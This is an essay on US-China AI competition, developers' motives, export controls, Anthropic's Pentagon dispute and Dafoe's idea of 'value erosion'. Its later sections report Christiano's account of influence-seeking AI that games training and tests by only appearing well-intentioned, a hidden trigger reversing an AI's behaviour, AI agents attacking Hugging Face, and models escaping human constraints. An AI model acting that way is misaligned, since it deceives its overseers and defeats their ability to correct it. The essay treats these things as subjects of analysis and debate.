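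Some Chinese developers reason in the same way. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expected AI to match his own skills within a year. Liu made the replacement argument that if he slacked off or sabotaged the work, other companies would end his career anyway, so he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race". He especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He feared that a few companies would dominate the world, and he wanted everyone to have cheap, open access to the technology, which would help everyone except those companies. Liu speaks only for himself, but his post shows that fear of the other side can motivate people in both countries.

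OpenAI's language has hardened as well. In June 2023, Altman told a Beijing conference by video that he hoped Chinese researchers would help make AI safe. In July 2024, he wrote in the *Washington Post* that the world would get either a democratic version of AI led by the United States and its allies or an authoritarian one, with no third option. In March 2025, OpenAI told the American government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", as Abiri records. Google took a milder tone in its submission that month, describing a global competition in which policy would determine the outcome.

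Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind co-wrote Google's statement that democracies should lead AI development. But he has also repeatedly proposed an international research centre for AGI, modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, that would let countries share the results.

### What the two governments say

American officials have talked more openly about winning. President Trump's AI plan of July 2025 was titled *Winning the Race*. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off".

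By late 2026 the US government was also talking to China about shared dangers. In September, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a system for warning each other of serious AI incidents. But Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

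Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI on 19 November. Jacques Thibodeau's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) recounts that Trump said the next day that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". Bessent said both leaders wanted humans always to take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

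China's best-known statement on the subject appeared in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, four days before Trump's remark. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing added that AI could develop goals that humans don't expect during an "intelligence explosion" and might even threaten human survival, and that no country could deal with such risks alone.

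Thibodeau reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the danger to humanity in such an authoritative outlet. But some readers took it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy, and Qing did not call for slowing down. In the same essay, Qing accused unnamed countries of destroying the trust needed to cooperate on military AI by imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs. That complaint would serve China's interests whether or not its leaders feared losing control.

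Earlier Chinese commentary was quicker to blame the United States. In July, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?") (Zhong Yan, 2026), attributed the attack by OpenAI's agents on the platform Hugging Face to American inattention to safety. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, China's commerce ministry described his essay as further proof of a pursuit of "technological hegemony". Officials in each country can thus believe in the danger and still blame the other country for it.

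*携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Building a fair global AI governance system together"), published on *Qiushi*'s website in late November, suggests that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health, and build trust from there. We would expect this from Powell's argument, since neither country can easily use a better flood warning to attack the other.

### Is the race real, or made by talk?

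In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at the University of Cambridge, warned that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if no race existed, because it could make people rush and neglect safety, and make cooperation look naive. A real race would add the risk of conflict, and a victory would add the risk that the winner gained too much power. They urged researchers and governments to describe AI as something to develop for the common good.

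In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that there was little evidence that China was racing the United States to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that claims of such a race could help cause one. The Cairo Review's essay makes a similar case, arguing that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, have few or no military links, and concentrate on civilian uses.

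The essay also describes how the belief that the first to reach AGI will dominate could cause a war. A government that thinks its rival is close might attack the rival's data centres, or China might move against Taiwan, where a single company makes most of the advanced chips that American developers use. This could happen even if neither government wanted to dominate, as long as each believed the other was about to, much as a false belief in a missile gap led Americans to build more missiles.

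American chip controls cannot have created China's ambition to lead in AI. In 2017, five years before the United States imposed its broad controls in October 2022, China's national AI plan already aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But wanting to lead an industry is different from wanting to build superintelligence first, and American officials may have confused the two.

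Chinese companies have since moved closer to the goal that Americans attribute to them. According to Thibodeau, Zhipu wants its next model to train itself entirely, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called the idea of AI improving itself "very plain". Chinese companies now seem to Thibodeau to take human-level AI seriously, but mostly not superintelligence. If he is right, many of them do not yet think they are competing for the decisive prize that worries Amodei.

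It is hard to tell how much American talk of a race contributed to this change. Chinese companies also had commercial reasons to copy OpenAI's success, and they would have noticed ChatGPT without such talk. By late 2026 companies in both countries were competing to build the best models, but the claim that whichever country comes first will dominate the other remains a forecast.

### Holding China back as a safety policy

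American developers can support chip controls either to gain time for safety or simply to win. The controls are a useful test of their aims because what developers do with the lead should show which of these they want.

Amodei's reasoning resembles the case in Armstrong and colleagues' model where every team knows every other team's skill. The leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, so a larger lead allows more care. But the controls may also increase enmity, and they make the leader more careful only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than enmity does. If the lead doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 while enmity doubles from 0.5 to 1, safety stays at 0.4.

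The Chinese response to Amodei's September essay suggests that hostility does harm. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports the export controls but thinks that describing the situation in aggressively adversarial terms makes good outcomes less likely. Governments may find it hard to separate the controls from such language, since they have to give some reason for the controls.

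But the controls have not ended cooperation. Trump and Xi agreed on their warning system less than a month after the Chinese ministry's outburst, although the Cairo Review's essay had argued in 2025 that American policy would prevent any international system for AI safety. They kept talking in November even though, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), the United States had just imposed new curbs on AI chips. These agreements are modest and concern accidents and misunderstandings, which both sides want to avoid.

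The American government has also let Nvidia sell AI chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. It banned sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025, then allowed them that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. In December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 for a 25% share. The government evidently cared about money and good relations with China too, since it would be unlikely to allow these sales if it thought AI would decide who dominates the world.

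Amodei has opposed such sales throughout. In the 2025 interview, he said that only very strong evidence of a threat to every country could persuade the two powers to slow down together, and he told people who wanted a pause to find that evidence. In September 2026, after the attack by OpenAI's agents, he proposed that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, which suggests that he doesn't only want to win. But he also wanted the United States to stay ahead and keep its export controls while companies slowed down. It could do this by accepting a smaller lead, as he had suggested in 2025. If it never gives up any of its lead for safety, the lead will not have served the purpose he gave for it.

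### Belief, convenience and pressure

A company can sincerely believe that China is a threat and also find the belief useful. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the claim that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but it did not become law. Supporters defended the ban partly by warning that China would otherwise win. Abiri thinks the claim persists because companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories.

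His argument applies whether or not the race is real. He accepts that national security matters but argues that deregulation harms it, because rivals soon catch up while everyone remains exposed to unsafe systems. The argument is persuasive for rules that prevent accidents or theft with little burden on developers. It is weaker if a rule causes a long delay and a short lead decides the outcome.

One test of a company's sincerity is whether it also supports rules that would restrict its own conduct. Amodei told ChinaTalk that people who warned that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down were "absolutely correct". Yet he has supported state laws requiring AI companies to disclose their safety procedures, and in 2026 he proposed letting the government block the release of dangerous models. He evidently does not use China as a reason to reject all regulation. But chip controls also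 hurt some of Anthropic's competitors. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that the company competes with freely available Chinese models, as Stan reports. Amodei's support for the controls is therefore weaker evidence of his motives than his support for rules that bind Anthropic.

China also explains only part of the pressure on American companies. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin describes Anthropic and OpenAI as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, since neither wants to slow down if the other might take advantage. Investors add to the pressure, and AI stocks fell after the companies' leaders called for restraint. These pressures would remain even if China had no AI industry. In the 2025 interview, Amodei distinguished the rivalry among American companies from the one with China. A law can bind every American company, but he described the United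 States and China as in "Hobbesian international anarchy", with no authority above them.

China's progress is a better reason to be cautious about slowing the whole American industry than it is for one American company to try to outrun another. A company that cites China to explain why it must release a product before an American competitor is using an argument about the national interest for a commercial purpose.

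### When the Pentagon objected to a company's limits

A developer that wants its country to lead in AI may still refuse to support some of its government's uses of that lead. Anthropic sought assurances that the American military would not use its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work. Zhou Li saw a contradiction in the military treating a leading AI developer as a danger when it had reportedly used generative AI to select targets in Iran.

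Courts have disagreed about the designation. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one version of it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) says the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that the company had asked all of the court's judges to reconsider. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

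The limits Anthropic wanted were narrow. In his 2026 essay on policy, Amodei accepts that democracies may need fully autonomous weapons against foreign enemies, provided that courts and senior commanders oversee them. He wants to ban their domestic use and stop the government from buying Americans' personal data in bulk. He was defending democratic control of military AI, one of his stated reasons for wanting democracies to lead.

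Anthropic kept these limits even though doing so hurt the company, which is good evidence that it values them. Keeping them may have helped it recruit staff and win customers, so the net sacrifice is hard to measure. Google, by contrast, had dropped its pledge against weapons without any such government pressure.

Rivalry with China may have made the Pentagon less willing to accept limits, but it is not the only explanation. Armed forces usually dislike letting a supplier decide how they use what they buy, and the United States was at war with Iran. Still, Amodei's argument may have strengthened the government's position. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen whom Stan quotes, observed that once people describe AI as decisive for national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". Governments seldom let the owners of such infrastructure set the terms of its use. If the September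 ruling survives, developers that limit military use will risk losing defence contracts to competitors that do not.

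## Could competition decide which values last?

A developer that refuses some military work can probably survive losing one contract. But if similar choices recur for generations, those who refuse may steadily lose their share of money and power. Dafoe calls this danger "value erosion". He argues that just as a race pushes people to sacrifice safety for speed, a high-stakes contest pushes them to sacrifice anything they value that lowers their performance. In the long run, the countries, organisations or AI systems that remain may be those best adapted to competing, whether or not anyone wanted a world like that.

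Dafoe's present-day examples include privacy and relative equality. He also cites notes that Mark Zuckerberg prepared for an appearance before Congress. If anyone proposed breaking up Facebook, Zuckerberg planned to answer that this would strengthen Chinese companies.

### How a small handicap adds up

Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and earn a return of 5% a year. The first reinvests all of its return, while the second spends a fifth of it on things it values, such as art, leisure or care for the weak, so its wealth grows by only 4% a year.

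| Years | First group's wealth | Second group's wealth | Second group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 50 | 11 | 7 | 38% |
| 100 | 132 | 51 | 28% |
| 200 | 17,293 | 2,551 | 13% |
| 500 | 39 billion | 329 million | 0.8% |

Nobody in either group has changed their mind, and after a century the second group is about 50 times as rich as when it started. Its falling share matters only if the two groups compete for something limited, such as land or political influence, or if the first group can use its wealth to take what the second has.

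The gap in growth also has to last. If both groups stop growing after 100 years, the second keeps its 28%. No real economy is likely to multiply its wealth 329 million times, so the pressure might end before the second group's share becomes tiny. Dafoe notes that the nuclear arms race largely levelled off once a country could be sure of retaliating. A 300th warhead added little, and China kept fewer than that for decades. He thinks AI may keep rewarding whoever goes further, which would leave less room for other aims.

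Some values also strengthen a group enough to make up for the resources it spends on them. If care for the weak makes people trust one another and work together better, the second group may grow as fast as the first. The argument applies only to values that make a group less competitive overall.

### What might disappear

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what would survive unending competition. He suggested that people may enjoy art, humour and sport partly because these once showed off their abilities to possible mates and allies. If future minds could prove their abilities more easily, for example by letting an auditor inspect them, such displays would waste effort. Minds that people can copy and edit might also hand over more and more of their functions to specialised software, until nobody conscious remained. Bostrom presented these as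 possibilities, not predictions.

The economist Robin Hanson worked out one such economy in detail in *The Age of Em* (2016). Its workers are "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. If running an em costs 10 a day and it can earn 15, employers will make more copies until the wage falls to 10, because copying is cheap. An em that spends a fifth of its working time playing the violin will then earn 8 and can no longer pay for its computer. It is in the same position as the very ethical firm in Dewatripont and Tirole's model that is already selling at cost.

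Dafoe reads Hanson's *The Age of Em* as a scenario in which most value is lost unless it suits market competition. Hanson is more optimistic, and expects many of the ems (emulated human minds) to like their work and find their lives worth living. They disagree partly about what counts as a loss, since a world full of people who love working might seem bleak only to people who don't love working.

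In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a kind of selection that could happen much sooner. Some organisms, corrupt officials and growth-obsessed companies try to expand their own influence. They tend to succeed, so they can dominate a complex system unless others compete with or suppress them. Christiano calls these "greedy" patterns, and thinks AI training could produce them too. Developers try many variants of a system and keep those that score well. An AI that wanted influence would try to score well, because useful systems are given more to do.

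Testing for good intentions could make this worse, because it also rewards systems that only seem to have them. A company that promotes executives who appear scrupulous has a similar problem. Christiano wrote that he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems.

### Saving now and spending later

The second group could keep its half of the wealth by reinvesting everything for 100 years. If it then began spending 1% of its wealth each year on what it values, it could spend 2.6 times as much as if it had done so from the start.

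Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, applied this reasoning to outer space in 2012. He imagined two civilisations spreading through the universe, one that wants to create happy lives and another that only wants to spread. The first could expand almost as fast as the second and create happy lives later. Its probes would need a few extra instructions, which Shulman guessed might slow them by a trillionth. Over ten billion light-years, they would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind. Because the universe is expanding, only a limited number of galaxies are within reach, so this gap could not grow forever. Hanson replied that the plan could work but would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

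In 2013 Christiano argued that selection favours patience, because patient investors end up with more money and people who care about the future may have more children in order to shape it. He expected the most influential values in a thousand years to be those of people who had cared about what would happen then. He thought these people's wishes would be fairly altruistic, because self-interest mostly concerns the near term, but he admitted that his evidence came largely from academics and intellectuals. Selection for patience could also favour tyrants who save for the long term.

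According to Christiano, this hasn't happened already partly because people cannot copy their values reliably. The founders of a charity can expand it only by hiring, and its aims slowly drift towards those of the people available to hire. AI systems might preserve their aims much more exactly. That would help a patient altruist but would also preserve any mistakes in what the altruist wanted.

Patience is less useful when acting on a value can't be postponed. Someone who wants to reduce poverty can invest now and give later, but someone who refuses to lie or to employ children has to bear the cost immediately.

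In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano later named the condition that patient people need. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with bad aims could use to gain influence, a similarly sized group of people could use an equivalent one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that this is always true, and in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* he listed several ways it could fail. Good people may refuse to lie or steal, stop to reflect while others act, or have to protect fragile human bodies. Competitors who don't care what their successors will want can also skip the work of passing on their values.

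Carlsmith's most worrying case is "locusts", his name for agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They would burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. In an ordinary wasteful race, all the competitors would prefer to slow down together, so they can gain by agreeing to do so. Locusts have no reason to agree, much like developers who care only about how their payoff compares with their rivals'.

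One reader replied that there was about an 80% chance that defence would be easier than attack in space. If it is, other civilisations could keep what they had. Leaving locusts alone might then reduce the future's expected value by only about 20%, assuming everything is lost if attack is easier. The estimate is little more than a guess, but it shows how much depends on whether a small group can defend itself.

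The computer scientist Wei Dai raised a more practical objection to Christiano's assumption. People misjudge what they want, and an AI that respects its owner's wishes will act on those mistakes. It could lose to an AI that pursues its own aims without being held back by an owner's errors. Christiano answered that the owner doesn't have to choose the strategy, and can ask the AI to make money and keep her in control of it. He still worried that people would hand their resources to AI systems with bad aims because it seemed a good idea at the time.

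### Does history refute the argument?

Over the past two centuries, countries have competed fiercely while most of their people have become richer, healthier and freer. This seems hard to reconcile with value erosion. Dafoe answers that the period was unusual because competition made people more valuable. Industrial machines raised the productivity of human labour, and later economies depended on educated workers who were free to think for themselves. Governments that wanted to be strong therefore had reason to educate their citizens and keep their support.

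In the interview *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, Dafoe says that the typical person's health and welfare probably declined between the rise of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Farming still spread, partly because farmers could feed more people on the same land and so outnumber their neighbours.

The interview also discusses Japan, whose rulers had deliberately limited technological change for centuries. In 1853, American steam-powered warships arrived and forced the country to open to trade. Within 15 years, a new government was rushing to catch up. The new technology brought many benefits, but competition had left Japan's rulers little chance of preserving the society they wanted. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) gives the example of the samurai, whose skill with swords was no match for conscripted peasants with modern guns.

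Dafoe expects the favourable trend to weaken if AI replaces more human labour than it assists. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, explains how this could affect politics. Industrial countries built welfare states to prevent socialist revolution. If machines could do the work and fight the wars, the rich and powerful would have less to fear from the public and less to gain from educating it. They might stop supporting public schools, and would have little incentive to accept a basic income for people who had lost their jobs. Carvalho calls this a tail risk.

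Oil-rich countries offer a partial test, because their governments can collect money from oil instead of from workers, though even the richest still need people to staff their offices and armies. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth tended to hinder democracy. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a longer period and found no such effect. Norway was a stable democracy when it discovered oil and has remained one, so institutions can evidently outlast some of the conditions that helped create them.

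In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues broadened Dafoe's argument, claiming that people could lose control without any AI system seizing power. Companies would replace workers with AI because their competitors did. Governments would come to rely on taxes from AI rather than from wages, and AI would produce more of the culture that shapes opinion. Today, voters can restrain companies, and workers can strike against their employers or the government. But these checks all depend on institutions needing people, so they could weaken together.

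Critics reply that if AI systems do what their owners ask, people could have them watch for this danger and warn of it in time to change the law. This is a strong objection to the idea that people would lose control without noticing, but a weaker one to the argument about competitive pressure, because a country might see the danger and still fear falling behind if it held back alone. People who own little besides their ability to work would also have few AI systems to act for them.

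Even so, the loss of human jobs would not by itself remove human values. Carlsmith compares this to hiring a guard to protect one's children. The guard does the work, but the parent's love directs it. Similarly, AI systems could do nearly all the work while people decided what it was for. Dafoe's answer shows that most people could lose the bargaining power that has protected them, but not who would hold that power afterwards or what they would want.

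### Customers, voters and the law

The values of a technology's makers may matter less than this argument suggests. AI companies have to obey the law and offer what customers want, and a company that imposes its own preferences can lose business to one that doesn't. Public opinion affects what people buy and what governments allow. Competition may therefore give the public more influence over a technology than any single developer has.

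Evidence from hospitals and garages suggests competition works best when customers can judge what they are getting and the harm falls on them. *What failure looks like* warns that AI could widen the gap between what people can measure and what they care about. A police force that wants fewer reported crimes can prevent crimes, but it can also discourage people from reporting them. Better tools for reducing reported crimes could make both methods more effective.

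Customers also need alternatives. Training the most capable models is so expensive that only a few companies may be able to do it, and a government could take over the work entirely. If most people lost their wages, their influence as customers would depend mainly on how much they owned.

Dafoe takes a middle position on how far the public can steer technology. He says technology only "opens doors", while military and economic competition pushes societies through them. People can still influence how a technology develops, who develops it and what they use it for first. Such choices can last a long time. Paris, for example, still has the wide boulevards that its builders wanted partly so that cavalry could reach riots quickly.

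### Rule by the winner

Stopping value erosion requires restraining the competitors who would gain most by giving up their values. Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton" could do this reliably. A singleton is a single decision-making authority at the highest level, which could be anything from a democratic world government to a dictatorship.

Carlsmith suggests that such control might have to be intrusive, limiting reproduction, economic growth, new technology and the settlement of space. It reminds him of the Greek god Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. A world run this way might also stop learning, and those in charge could be wrong about which values deserved protection. When a company or country goes badly wrong today, people can often leave for another, or at least see that others are doing better. They could do neither under a single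 world authority.

The fear of value erosion can also make people want to win outright. In the growth example, the second group can expect to hold 28% of the wealth after 100 years and less than 1% after 500. If it had an even chance of seizing everything now, its average share would be 50%, though half the time it would end up with nothing. A group that believed in value erosion might take that gamble to protect art and the care of the weak. If its rival saw this, the rival would have a reason to strike first. Both would then be pursuing a zero-sum goal, even if neither wanted to dominate.

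Allowing competition to continue doesn't guarantee that many people's values will count, either. In Carvalho's scenario, rivalry between countries leads governments to exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies use this advantage to buy up other businesses, until most competition within countries has ended and a few giants in the United States and China control much of the world's economy.

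### Limiting competition without ending it

Competitors can sometimes protect a value by agreeing on a common rule and still compete over everything else. If both groups in the growth example had to spend a fifth of their return on care for the weak, both would grow by 4% and each would keep its half. Laws on child labour and pollution work much the same way within a country. But if a third group stayed outside the agreement and grew by 5%, it would gradually overtake the other two, so the rule has to cover nearly everyone who can compete.

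Dafoe suggests that independent organisations could set standards for their member countries and check compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear materials. Inspectors have to see enough to reassure each country without exposing any country's military secrets. He expects this to be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI has many more civilian uses and its development is more widely spread.

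Carvalho's main remedies are competition policy and changes to political institutions. Preventing a few companies from controlling AI would keep power more widely spread, but it would not stop companies from sacrificing their values to keep up with competitors. Competition policy would also need common rules like those Dafoe wants.

Someone in Carlsmith's audience proposed a narrower restriction that would allow every set of values except those of locusts. This would leave much more freedom than a singleton that chose one set of values for everybody. Carlsmith replied that the other disadvantages that good values can face would still need attention. An authority would also have to decide who counted as a locust, and it could abuse that power. Carlsmith still thinks that the best futures would require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least against locusts.

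Advanced AI might make agreements easier by finding bargains that people have missed. Dafoe is wary of relying on this. AI systems could have much more varied aims than people do, and even a system open to inspection could contain a hidden trigger that reversed its behaviour. Better cooperation can also hurt those left out, as when companies form a cartel.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives a reason for hope even if only a narrow range of futures would be very good. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are everywhere because engineers were trying to build them. People might likewise reach a good future by aiming for it. But engineers could learn from crashes and try again, which would be much harder if bad values had already taken over. Natural selection also produced wings more than once because flight helped animals survive, so that example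 gives hope only for values that help people compete.

Dafoe points out that value erosion is gradual, which may give governments more time to notice and respond than a sudden catastrophe would. But gradual losses are easy to ignore. In the first year of the growth example, the second group's share of the wealth falls only from 50% to 49.8%.
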